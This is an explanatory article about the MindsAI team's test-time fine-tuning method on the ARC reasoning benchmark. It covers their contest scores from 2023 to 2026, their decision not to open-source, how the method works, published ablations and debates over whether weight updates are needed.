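# MindsAI, Jack Cole and the case for test-time fine-tuning on ARC

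## Who MindsAI are and how they scored on ARC

MindsAI is a small research team that competes on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how efficiently a machine learns a new skill from a few examples. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman are the core of the team, and Michael Hodel joined them for the 2024 contest. They trained a language model on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, then trained it again briefly on each new puzzle before it answered. This method gave them the top score in the 2024 contest, which offered more than a million dollars in prizes, but they won no money because they didn't share their code.

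### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle, or task, starts with a few demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new input grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. Most tasks have two to six pairs, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) puts the median at three. Cole and Osman's paper on the method, *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (2025), gives an easy example in which every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and the cyan and magenta cells don't change.

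The solver has two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt earns credit only if every cell is right. A full-sized grid can be filled in 10^900 ways, so random guessing has virtually no chance of success.

Chollet wanted to make it impossible to prepare for a particular task. Each task has its own logic, so memorised solutions are of little use on a new one. Facts about the world and skill with language don't help either. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or simple counting, which children have before about the age of four. People find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the hidden tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

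That first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks and 400 harder public evaluation tasks. Chollet held others back, and the contests scored entries on 100 of these, the private evaluation set. It matters a good deal which set a score comes from. *State of the art*, a set of research notes by another ARC competitor, quotes Chollet as saying in 2024 that systems usually score 10 to 20 points lower on the private tasks. Some of that gap comes from public tasks leaking into training data and influencing developers' choices, and some may come from the private tasks being harder. In June 2024, MindsAI's system scored 54% on the public evaluation set and 33% on the private one.

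### The team

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a narrower dataset, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. MindsAI built on test-time fine-tuning (TTFT), which does this after a new task arrives. The system makes practice puzzles from the task's demonstration pairs, trains on them to update its weights, and then answers.

Cole and Osman were working on ARC before there was much money in it. *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a community-kept list of resources, includes a post they wrote together in late 2023 on making models more efficient at ARC. Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos that ran the 2022 and 2023 contests, published the post.

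Hodel had taken the opposite approach to ARC, writing explicit programs to solve the tasks. He had built a small programming language whose commands are operations on grids, and had used it to write solutions to all 400 training tasks. It did not generalize well as a solver, and on the same list it scored 6 of the 100 hidden tasks. It was much more useful for making training data, since Hodel could use it to produce tens of thousands of new tasks. He is not an author of Cole and Osman's paper, but they credit him in a footnote with a significant part in the team's success in 2024.

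### From 34 tasks to 55.5%

When MindsAI started, neural networks had a poor reputation on ARC. The winning program in the first public contest, held on the data-science platform Kaggle in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about a fifth of the private tasks. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Brute-force search like the winner's remained the dominant approach for three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' paper on the newest version of the benchmark.

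Cole and Osman report that an early version of their system took first place in Lab42's 2023 contest, the ARCathon. Sources differ slightly on the score that followed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), gives the team 34% on the private set in 2023, and *Awesome ARC* also lists Cole with 34 of 100 hidden tasks. The organisers of the 2024 contest start their account from 33%. The best result on Lab42's leaderboard was 34, while the 33% that Chollet cited in June 2024 was the figure on Kaggle, so these are probably two runs on two leaderboards, one task apart.

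The lead was small. Mitchell notes that the top two programs of 2020 would have scored 31% if combined, and Hodel had submitted an ensemble that also reached 31%. The result was new because it came from a fine-tuned language model, working on tasks it could not have seen.

In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, with $500,000 for any team that reached 85% on the private set. Entries had to finish within 12 hours and run offline, so they could not call a large commercial model over the internet. Eleven days after the launch, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) congratulated Cole, Osman and Hodel of MindsAI on a private-set record of 39%. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* announced that the team reached 41% in July, the first score above 40% in the benchmark's history. Mitchell, writing while the contest was still running, reported a score of 43%,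 and at the end of August ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) reported the team's third record in a row.

Mitchell attributed most of the increase in score, from 34% to 43%, to extra computation, which let the team generate more examples and train on them both before and during the test. This was an outsider's interpretation, and the team had described its approach in interviews but had not published the details. Better training data could also have contributed.

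MindsAI had scored 55.5% on the private set when the contest closed in November, but ARC Prize (2024) named the ARChitects the winner, with 53.5%. The next team scored 40%. The ARChitects also had a run that scored 56.5%, but it came too late to count.

In their 2025 paper, Cole and Osman give the team's best private-set score as 58%, dated only to 2024. The organisers gave 55.5% in their closing announcement, so the 58% presumably comes from a run outside the official result. The 55.5% is therefore the better single figure for MindsAI in the 2024 contest.

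The order of these scores doesn't matter much. On a set of 100 tasks, a percentage point is about one task, so the official winners trailed MindsAI by about two tasks. If the tasks count as a random sample of possible ARC tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about five points, and 53.5%, 55.5%, 56.5% and 58% are all within one standard error of each other. The comparison between the two teams is a little firmer than that because both faced the same tasks. The rise from 33% to 55.5% within one contest is far too large to be this kind of noise.

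When it announced the winners, ARC Prize described other weaknesses in the set. The same 100 tasks had been in use since 2019. By the organisers' count, teams had made about 10,000 submissions against them, and each score leaked a little information about the tasks. Brute-force entries in 2020 had together solved 49% of the tasks, so much of a 55.5% score may well come from tasks that cruder methods could also solve.

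### Why the top score won nothing

Only teams that open-sourced their solutions could win a prize. Mitchell had thought that every entrant had to release its code, and so expected MindsAI's method to become public. But a team could enter and appear on the leaderboard without publishing its solution. MindsAI did this, and the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects.

In *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a March 2025 episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Osman said the team's reason was that $25,000 was not enough to justify handing over the full pipeline. By then MindsAI had been acquired by Tufa Labs, a young research lab in Zurich founded by Benjamin Crouzier. Cole and Osman's paper describes MindsAI as the lab's core research team. Tufa Labs also sponsored the episode, so no one on it was likely to press Osman about the team's reason.

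The explanation is believable. A pipeline that leads a well-publicised contest is probably worth more than $25,000 to a lab that wants to hire its makers. The public record doesn't show whether the team was already in talks with Tufa Labs when it had to choose, so the acquisition may have been a motive or may have come afterwards.

ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on ARC. It conceded that its incentive for open-sourcing was "not quite compatible with these types of teams", citing MindsAI as evidence, and promised to redesign its leaderboards for 2025.

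Because of the refusal, MindsAI missed out on the prize money and was left out of some histories. *ARC-AGI-3*, written by the organisers, describes test-time training, the wider term for updating a model's weights at test time, as the breakthrough of 2024 and gives its score as 53.5%, which was the ARChitects' score.

### The 2025 contest

The following year's contest used ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the old format but has more complex tasks. The contest also changed which scores entrants could see. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), every submission ran on 240 unseen tasks. Scores on 120 of them, the semi-private set, appeared immediately on the public leaderboard. The organisers hid each team's score on the other 120, the private set, until the team had open-sourced its solution, and these private scores decided the final standings. A team could still lead the public leaderboard without releasing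 its code, but it would have no official private score to compare with the winners'.

This time MindsAI published. It scored 12.64% on the private set, finishing third and winning $5,000. ARC Prize had earlier listed the team, as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", at 15.42% on the contest leaderboard. Both figures are in circulation, and ARC Prize (2025) prints them on the same results page. They come from different sets of tasks, and the 12.64% determined the final ranking. The gap is about three tasks in 120. It could be due to chance, or to keeping whichever version scored best on the half of the tasks with visible scores, as is natural in any contest with a live leaderboard.

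In 2025 the team opened its code for $5,000, a fifth of the $25,000 it had turned down the year before, which doesn't fit well with Osman's explanation for that refusal. The 2025 contest also offered a $700,000 grand prize for scoring 85% on the private set, but at 15% on the leaderboard, the team was too far away for that to affect its decision to publish. Secrecy had probably lost most of its value by then. The ARChitects had released a competitive system that also trained at test time, and Cole and Osman had written up their own method. Publishing also helps a lab that is looking for recruits.

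NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, came first with 24.03%, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Chollet and colleagues describe NVARC's entry as an extension of the ARChitects' 2024 system with much more synthetic training data, and MindsAI's as a heavily engineered pipeline around TTFT. The winning entry therefore still used TTFT, but MindsAI no longer had the best system using it.

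These scores were achieved under tight limits on hardware and time, so they are a poor guide to the best that any AI system could do on the same benchmark. NVARC's entry cost about $0.20 a task to run. By June 2026, Land had reported 72.9% on the semi-private set with a system built on commercial models, at $38.99 a task (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026).

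In 2026, Tufa Labs' open-source entry won the first milestone prize on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with interactive games. ARC Prize describes the entry as an off-the-shelf model that runs locally and writes code to play the games. The team found that hand-built tools made the system perform worse.

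## How the MindsAI method works and what was measured

Cole and Osman train their language model on ARC-like puzzles, code and ordinary language tasks. They then fine-tune it on each new task, have it answer several rotated and reflected copies of that task, and choose the final grid by a vote among the answers.

### Turning grids into text

The model handles only text, so every grid becomes a string of digits, with one digit for each colour and a space between rows. The whole task is a single string that starts with the word "solve", followed by the numbered demonstration pairs, the test input and a label for the missing output grid, which the model then generates.

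Cole has put the team's 2025 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the account name mindware. These models use a slightly richer format. In an example from *arc-codet5-660m*, the page for the main model, a three-by-three ring of 1s around a 0 becomes "11 3 3 10 111 101 111". The last three groups of digits are the rows. The header before them gives the length of the rows as text (nine digits and two spaces make 11), then the height, the width and the colours in order of appearance. The model also writes the header, so it has to predict the size and colours of its answer before it writes the first cell.

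A task in this form can be very long. Three demonstration pairs and a test input make seven grids, or 6,300 cells if every grid is full-sized. Cole and Osman therefore chose LongT5, a version of Google's T5 language model that accepts long inputs. Its encoder reads the task, and its decoder writes the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

In the encoder, every token can draw on every other token in the task. Many language models have only a decoder, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Such a model processes the first input grid before the matching output, so it can't yet identify which features of the grid are relevant. Cole and Osman report that their encoder-decoder did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size, though they give no scores. They think the encoder's two-way attention is the main reason, but they couldn't test it separately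 from the other differences between the designs.

The model predicts the output grid directly, which ARC researchers call transduction. The main alternative is program synthesis, which finds a program that reproduces the demonstration pairs and then runs it on the test input. A program is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the demonstration pairs. The team tried having the model write code, but this did worse than direct prediction in early trials.

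### Training before the test

LongT5 had already learned from a large body of ordinary text. The team trained it further on a wide mix of data, including question answering, short stories, science and mathematics problems, questions about images, and code. Cole and Osman found that adding language tasks improved results on ARC and that adding code improved them more. They attribute the larger gain to the closer attention to context that code demands, since a program has variables and dependencies to track. They don't give figures for either effect.

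The ARC-like puzzles came from several generators. One picked operations from a small programming language for grids and applied them to make a new puzzle. It recorded the operations it used, so the team could train the model to name them as well as to draw the output grid. Training on both worked better than training on either alone. Other generators used equations, damaged patterns for the model to repair, and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to the colours of its neighbours. The team also made text puzzles from 100 operations on strings. These were structured like ARC tasks but were mostly harder.

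In early 2024 the team added RE-ARC, Hodel's program for generating new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Cole and Osman say this improved performance, but again they give no figure.

They also over-specified their synthetic puzzles, giving more evidence for the rule than a solver strictly needs. If the demonstration pairs fit two rules and the training answer always follows one of them, the model can learn a fixed preference for that rule. It would then apply that preference to new tasks instead of working out the rule from the pairs.

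### Test-time fine-tuning

A new task has no answer to train on, but its demonstration pairs do. TTFT uses them as follows:

1. Take one demonstration pair out of the task and treat its input grid as a test question. Its output grid is the known answer.
2. Keep the remaining pairs as the demonstrations for this smaller task.
3. Make variants of the smaller task by rotating or reflecting every grid in the same way, swapping colours consistently throughout, and reordering the demonstrations.
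4. Train the model briefly on the variants, updating all of its weights.
5. Give the updated model the original task, with all its demonstration pairs.

A task with three demonstration pairs gives three held-out questions, one for each pair. There are eight ways to rotate and reflect a grid, including leaving it unchanged, and two ways to order the remaining pairs. This makes 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 variants. In general, a task with n pairs has 8 × n! variants, so two pairs give 16 and four give 192.

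Ten colours can be relabelled in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, which raises the upper limit to about 174 million variants of the three-pair task. Most tasks use fewer colours. A task with four has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 distinct relabellings and at most 241,920 variants. The system never runs short of practice puzzles, but all of them come from the same three examples. If a wrong rule fits all three pairs, a transformed version of that rule fits every variant too.

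Besides adding training data, the variants stop the model from relying on memorised colours. In the example task where red cells gain yellow corners, a relabelled copy might have green cells gaining grey corners, so the model has to read the colours from the demonstrations each time. The same applies to directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025), a study of a different TTFT system, compared fine-tuning with and without augmentation and found that augmentation helped. The study attributes this to the system practising movements missing from the original examples, since a half-turn changes a task about shifting cells right into one about shifting them left.

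Updating every weight is the most computationally demanding way to fine-tune. Less demanding methods, such as low-rank adaptation, train only a small set of added weights. Cole and Osman chose full updates because they are simple and reliable, but acknowledge that other methods might also work.

They don't state whether they restore the original weights before starting the next task. Fine-tuning "for each task at test time" suggests that each run starts from the same weights, but it could also describe a model that carries its changes from task to task. Both are realistic options, since the ARChitects switched to a separate run for each task only in 2025. A reset would limit each task to its own demonstration pairs, whereas without one the model could also learn from the pairs of the other hidden tasks, and the score would partly measure learning across the whole test set.

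Cole and Osman also leave out the number of training steps and the learning rate, so another team could not reproduce their runs exactly.

### Choosing an answer

After fine-tuning, the decoder writes the output grid token by token and can't go back to correct a mistake. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each cell right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a ten-by-ten grid correctly only about 37% of the time.

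Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at once. At each step it extends them all and drops the least probable. A correct token that looked second-best can then survive until later tokens make it look better.

The team combines beam search with AIRV, which stands for Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote:

1. Rotate or reflect every grid in the task.
2. Have the model predict the output for the transformed task.
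3. Undo the transformation on the predicted grid.
4. Repeat with other transformations and choose the grid that comes up most often, or the one in which the model has most confidence.

If the eight orientations produce three identical grids and five others that all differ, the grid with three votes wins, even though most of the predictions were different. Cole and Osman argue that this works because a task has only one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so a reasonably good model's mistakes tend to differ from one another. The vote will help much less if the model misreads the rule in the same way in every orientation. Beam search alone can't supply such a vote because it doesn't produce the same answer twice.

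### What each part added

Cole and Osman tested three versions of LongT5 on the 100 tasks of the private evaluation set. They trained the base model, which is the middle size, on all their data. They lacked the resources to do the same for the small and large models, so they trained those on only about a tenth of it.

| Model | Plain model | AIRV only | TTFT + AIRV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, fully trained | 5% | 13% | 39% |
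| Small, partly trained | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, partly trained | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Cole and Osman describe the base model's gains as 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT, but these percentages are ratios of the new score to the old one. AIRV raised the score from 5% to 13%, an increase of 160%, and TTFT raised it from 13% to 39%, an increase of 200%. Together, they raised the score nearly eightfold.

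The rise from 13% to 39% is the best evidence in the table. That is 26 more tasks out of 100, and a score of 39% has a standard error of about five points. The two smaller gains from TTFT, of seven and eight tasks, are consistent with this. There is also some support from outside the team. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* compared the same pretrained language model with and without TTFT, and the model performed much worse without it.

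AIRV's contribution is less clear. Cole and Osman did not test TTFT without AIRV, so the vote might add a lot after fine-tuning or very little. The first gain, from 5% to 13%, probably reflects beam search as well as the vote, since they mention beam search in describing the AIRV runs but not the plain ones.

The large model had much less ARC training than the base model, yet it did better before fine-tuning and worse afterward. Cole and Osman infer that size matters most when the weights stay fixed, and that long training on ARC-like puzzles matters most for TTFT. They think a model that has already learned the basics of ARC has more room to learn something new at test time.

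The point about size has weak support. The large model's lead over the base model is only five tasks in each of the first two columns, which could easily be chance. The point about training seems better supported. Both partly trained models gained only seven or eight points from TTFT, despite their difference in size, while the fully trained model gained 26. But the fully trained model also differs in size from the other two, and large models take longer to fine-tune, so the large one may have had too little time. Cole and Osman doubt that speed is the whole explanation, because the small model also gained less than the base model. They didn't include the obvious control, a base model trained on a tenth of the data.

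The runs in the table had two hours on a single P100, a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. That is an average of 72 seconds per task for training and answering combined. The 2024 contest allowed 12 hours on the same type of processor, or just over seven minutes per task.

The extra time may explain some of the rise from 39% to 58%, the best score the team reports for 2024. Cole and Osman credit the rise to "more optimizations and extended ARC training" but don't say what the optimisations were. The 19-point gain is not far short of the 26 points that TTFT added in the table. The published tests give a fair idea of why the system reached 39%, but don't show how it then rose to the top of the leaderboard.

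### Additions in 2025

The 2025 entry kept TTFT and AIRV but used a different family of models. mindware describes the main solver as a modified version of CodeT5-large, Salesforce's encoder-decoder model for code. The team cut the decoder from 24 layers to 16. The model recovered from this with more training, but removing encoder layers did lasting harm. This fits the team's emphasis on reading the whole task well, although it is only one informal comparison.

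Training took about two years on specialised chips provided by Google, so it must have overlapped with the 2024 contest, even though the models in Cole and Osman's paper are all versions of LongT5. The team also released a much smaller model with 77 million weights. mindware's *arc-codet5-small* recommends it for machines with limited memory and suggests combining it with the larger models for the best results.

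A second large model in the entry had been trained to correct wrong answers, a method MindsAI's *arc codet5 660m scr* calls span-corruption refinement. The team heavily damaged a correct output grid to imitate a wrong answer, then trained the model to write out the repaired grid when given the task and the damaged version. Having the model correct its own predictions did not improve results, so the team used the exercise only during test-time training, as an additional training task.

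Chollet and colleagues also list tokenizer dropout among the entry's techniques. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it, and it normally splits the same string the same way every time. If its vocabulary contains "0", "00" and "000", for example, it might always treat a row of three 0s as one token. With dropout, it sometimes picks a different match at random, so the same row could become "00" and "0", or three separate 0s, without any change to the grid.

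*LEMON-ZEST* (2026), a paper on language models for proteins, describes a version of the procedure. At each position, the tokenizer finds every vocabulary entry that matches the text. It usually takes its default match, but with a fixed probability it chooses another. The model then processes several copies of the same protein, each split differently, and the system averages the results.

For ARC, this would give extra variants of a task beyond the rotations, reflections and colour swaps, and their predictions could be put to a vote directly because there is no transformation to undo. It might also stop the model from relying on one way of grouping cells. Chollet and colleagues don't say how often MindsAI's tokenizer made a random choice, or whether the team used dropout for fine-tuning, for answering or for both.

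The 2025 entry also had more computing power than the runs in Cole and Osman's table. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by another team in the contest, entrants had four L4 graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 tasks. A system that divided the tasks evenly among the processors could give each task 12 minutes on one processor, ten times the 72 seconds available in the earlier tests.

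## Why the team says models must adapt at test time, and the objections

Cole and Osman argue that training beforehand can't fully prepare a model for ARC, because each task has a rule the model hasn't seen. They conclude that the model has to keep learning after it receives the task. Most results since 2024 support this, but the evidence is weaker for the team's choice to do that learning by updating the model's weights.

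### The team's case

Deep learning combines a neural network with an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. Developers usually run the optimiser during training, then freeze the weights and use the network alone. Cole and Osman point out that a network acquires useful abstractions only because an optimiser adjusts its weights. They reason that if every ARC task needs a new abstraction, the optimiser should keep running at test time.

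The weak point of this argument is the amount of data. Optimisers have a good record of finding abstractions in millions of examples, but an ARC task supplies about three. Brief fine-tuning might create a new abstraction from those, or might only select one the model already has.

Cole and Osman also think that ARC is closer to perception than to logic. Even a few basic concepts can combine into an almost endless number of transformations, so they see little hope of finding the right one by search. Neural networks do best on perceptual problems such as recognising objects, where nobody can write down all the rules. People tend to solve an ARC puzzle much faster than they could write a program for it.

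Program search has done better than this suggests. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that the contestant Agnis Liukis reached 40% on the private set with brute-force program search, well short of MindsAI's 55.5% but about the same as the 39% in Cole and Osman's table. They also note that program search and direct prediction tend to solve different tasks, so ARC is probably a mixture of perceptual puzzles and puzzles that suit explicit rules.

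A later result supports the same conclusion. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program searcher with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Combined with NVARC's system, which won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two contest scores are from different sets of hidden tasks.

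Cole and Osman illustrate their argument about "framing" with a task in which each grid contains several coloured lines, and the answer is the colour of the line that doesn't cross any other. In the first few demonstration pairs, that line may also be the thinnest. A solver that settles on "thinnest line" will pay attention to thickness and ignore the crossings. By the time it reaches a pair that contradicts its rule, it has already processed the earlier grids wrongly. Cole and Osman conclude that it has to process the whole task again, with the right framing from the start.

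TTFT gives the model a way to do this. When the contradicting pair is the held-out question, a model that looks for the thinnest line gets the answer wrong, and the optimiser changes the weights that led to the mistake. The model then reads the original task again with the updated weights. Training can correct the error only if the two rules give different answers on at least one pair.

This is a good argument for rereading, but a model can also reread a task with the same weights. As part of their own evidence, Cole and Osman cite research showing that language models handle a long prompt better when the question appears at both the beginning and the end, which does not change the weights.

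Cole and Osman also expect TTFT to improve precision. A model can find the right rule and still get one or two cells wrong. They think their models lack the depth to carry out every transformation perfectly at the first attempt, and that training on the task corrects this. They don't report how many wrong answers were near misses before and after fine-tuning, which would help show how much of the rise from 13% to 39% came from finding more rules and how much from applying them more accurately.

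### An independent test

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tested the same idea with Llama 3, Meta's family of open language models. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic ARC-like tasks, then trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each test task. They made up to 250 practice puzzles per task from the demonstration pairs, in much the same way as MindsAI.

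On the 400 public evaluation tasks, their model with 8 billion weights scored 18.3% without test-time training and 47.1% with it. The gain of about 115 tasks is far too large to be chance. But the higher score also includes a vote over transformed copies, so some of the gain may not come from the weight updates.

Akyürek and colleagues also ran a smaller model on 80 of these tasks, chosen to cover four levels of difficulty, and changed one part of the method at a time. The full method solved 29 tasks. (The paper prints this as 29%, but it also equates a loss of 16 tasks with a 55% drop, which only works if 29 is a count.) The changes had these effects:

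| Change to the method | Tasks lost |
|---|---:|
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps in the practice data | 16 |
| Practice on single pairs, without the others as context | 11 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 7 |

The shared adapter is the most informative of these for the team's case. It was trained on many ARC tasks, so sharing should have helped if the model only needed more general training. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the tasks required conflicting changes to the shared weights. Their result favours Cole and Osman's view that the model benefits from specialising in one task.

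The scores are probably too high. The tasks had been public for years, so Llama may have seen them in training, and Akyürek and colleagues chose their settings on the same 80 tasks they used for the comparisons. Their best system, which added program synthesis, scored about 62% on the public tasks but 47.5% on ARC Prize's semi-private set. Leakage is a less obvious explanation for the gain from test-time training, since the versions with and without it started from the same model. It could still have contributed if fine-tuning helped the model retrieve answers it had partly memorized.

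They ran a second experiment that avoids some of these problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in ordinary language. With ten examples of a task in its prompt and fixed weights, an 8-billion-weight Llama model averaged 50.5%. When it also trained on those ten examples, it averaged 57.8%. The experiment used no earlier training on similar synthetic tasks and no rotation of grids, so it compares learning from a prompt with learning through weight updates more fairly. The gain was much smaller than on ARC, and it varied by task. On evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes step-by-step calculation, the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

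### Whether the earlier training does the work

A critic could say that MindsAI's success came mostly from its long training on ARC-like puzzles, and that this training defeated the purpose of Chollet's test of efficient learning. The team's own results give this objection some support, since TTFT helped the fully trained model much more than the partly trained ones.

Cole and Osman agree that the earlier training is indispensable, but they say it teaches priors, the assumptions that make learning possible, rather than memorised solutions. Some of these priors are the core knowledge Chollet intended solvers to have. Others are habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every pair. The model even has to learn that grids come in input-output pairs. Without these priors, it would spend much of its effort working out what sort of problem it faced.

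They add that program synthesis relies on similar assumptions, which its programmers write in by hand.

This is a good reply to the charge of memorisation, because the private tasks were unpublished, but a weaker reply to the charge of inefficiency. Children have the core knowledge that ARC assumes without practising on ARC puzzles. A system that needs a huge number of puzzles to reach the same starting point is not an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, even if it then does well on new tasks.

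Other researchers have since shown that test-time learning can work without this preparation. CompressARC, a 2025 system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves about 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which is strong evidence that a few demonstration pairs contain enough information for an optimiser to learn some rules without earlier training.

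Training on several puzzles together raises the score. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small model that also starts from random weights, but trains on all the public training and evaluation puzzles at once, with the test answers hidden. It reached 44% on the public evaluation set after an hour and a half on one graphics processor, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The model uses no synthetic puzzles from outside ARC, so a score in this range doesn't require a training set as vast as MindsAI's. However, MindsAI scored 55.5% on private tasks, where scores tend to be lower than on the public ones Vakde used.

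Small models had improved considerably by late 2026. In ARC Prize results from that December, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It therefore had no earlier training on ordinary language, though it may have been trained on synthetic puzzles.

### Whether TTFT learns anything new

Simon Ouellette, another ARC competitor, compared TTFT with program synthesis in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*. The experiment used 14 training tasks built from simple operations: flipping a grid, shifting its contents by one row or column, and turning coloured cells green. Seven test tasks combined these operations in ways that the training tasks didn't. One required the solver to turn the cells green and then shift them diagonally.

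The TTFT system was Omni-ARC, which had finished second in the 2024 contest. Ouellette trained its model from random weights, so that it learned only from the 14 tasks, and removed augmentations that would have turned training tasks into test tasks. The program synthesis system, GridCoder 2, uses a small neural network to propose one line of a program at a time. It runs each line and gives the network the resulting grid before the network proposes the next line. With three minutes per puzzle, GridCoder 2 solved 80% and the TTFT system solved 10%.

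That is a poor result for a method that had done so well in the contest. To find out why, Ouellette restored the parts of Omni-ARC that the first experiment had removed:

| Starting weights | All augmentations | TTFT | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pretrained language model | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Pretrained language model | Yes | No | 50% |
| Random | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| Random | No | Yes | 10% |

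Most of the performance depended on pretraining, but TTFT raised the pretrained model's score from 50% to 90%. Ouellette concludes that TTFT mainly draws out knowledge the model has but fails to use, and found no substantial evidence that it lets the model learn new tasks at test time.

The experiment is a limited test of MindsAI's method. It has no version that starts from random weights and skips TTFT, so the 10% doesn't show how much TTFT added in that case. It also used only 14 training tasks, and Cole and Osman cite research in which networks memorised when they trained on a narrow range of tasks and learned how to learn only when the range was wide. GridCoder 2 had the same 14 tasks, but it also had a hand-made programming language with commands suited to building the answers.

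The results for single tasks favour TTFT more than the averages do. On the task that combines green cells with a diagonal shift, the pretrained model solved none of the puzzles without TTFT and 90% with it. The augmentations can't account for this, since a model with random starting weights and the same augmentations solved only 10%. The pretrained model could probably already recolour and shift grids, but it couldn't combine those skills until it had trained on the task.

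Chollet and colleagues describe TTFT in similar terms, as a "shallow recombination" of the many specialised functions in a pretrained model. They contrast it with program search, which combines a few general operations in longer chains. This account fits Ouellette's numbers better than Cole and Osman's claim that the optimiser creates new abstractions. A system that recombines old skills can still solve new tasks, but it will struggle with tasks that need a skill its training never supplied. CompressARC is a partial exception, since it has no earlier skills to combine.

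### Adapting without changing weights

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that no static system that predicted grids directly had scored above 11%. By static they meant a model with fixed weights that doesn't adapt to the task. They saw the gap between this score and those of TTFT systems as a sign that ordinary deep learning can't generalise to new tasks.

The 11% figure is too low. In Cole and Osman's table, AIRV without any weight updates scored 13% with the base model and 18% with the large one on the private set. Chollet and colleagues might count AIRV's vote over several answers as a form of adaptation, but their own report also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set, from one direct answer per puzzle. The differences are small for sets of 100 tasks, and even 18% is far below 55.5%, so the general point was sound for the models of 2024.

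Reasoning models soon made it harder to defend the view that weights have to change. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but their weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, about 20 points above their own best system, though o3 used far more computing power than a contest entry could. Chollet counts such models as part of a broader shift towards test-time adaptation, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. On that view, o3 supports the claim that a system must adapt, but shows that it can do so by writing out its reasoning instead of changing its weights.

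Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen just as sharply. In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four contest teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs, which acquired MindsAI, came second. All of these entries could run offline, but it isn't clear from the scores alone how much the entries relied on weight updates.

ARC-AGI-3 offers a more direct test, because researchers have run the same model on its games with different harnesses, the software that controls the model's input and memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in an ordinary harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised this to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. In their harness, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has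 happened so far, and revises the program when they are wrong.

These games were public, so the harness may suit them better than hidden ones. But changes to memory alone have also had large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the improvement to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when it grows too long. In the December results, ARC Prize lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in one that keeps its reasoning between moves. A model with fixed weights can evidently learn a lot about a new game if it can keep what it finds out.

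Such learning can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run that scored 62.7% cost $26,000, using a harness that let the model keep its own notes. The 2024 contest allowed each entry only about $10 of computing.

Tufa Labs itself now has a system that seems to adapt without weight updates. Its June 2026 entry for ARC-AGI-3, called The Duck, uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model receives the state of the game as Python variables, examines it with code, makes a move and looks at the result. ARC Prize says the system drops its oldest messages to make room for new ones, and mentions no training during play. The team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text.

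Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, though that entry may have worked differently from the one in June. The Duck also doesn't necessarily show that the MindsAI team changed its mind. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) features five members of the lab's ARC-AGI-3 team, and neither Cole nor Osman is among them.

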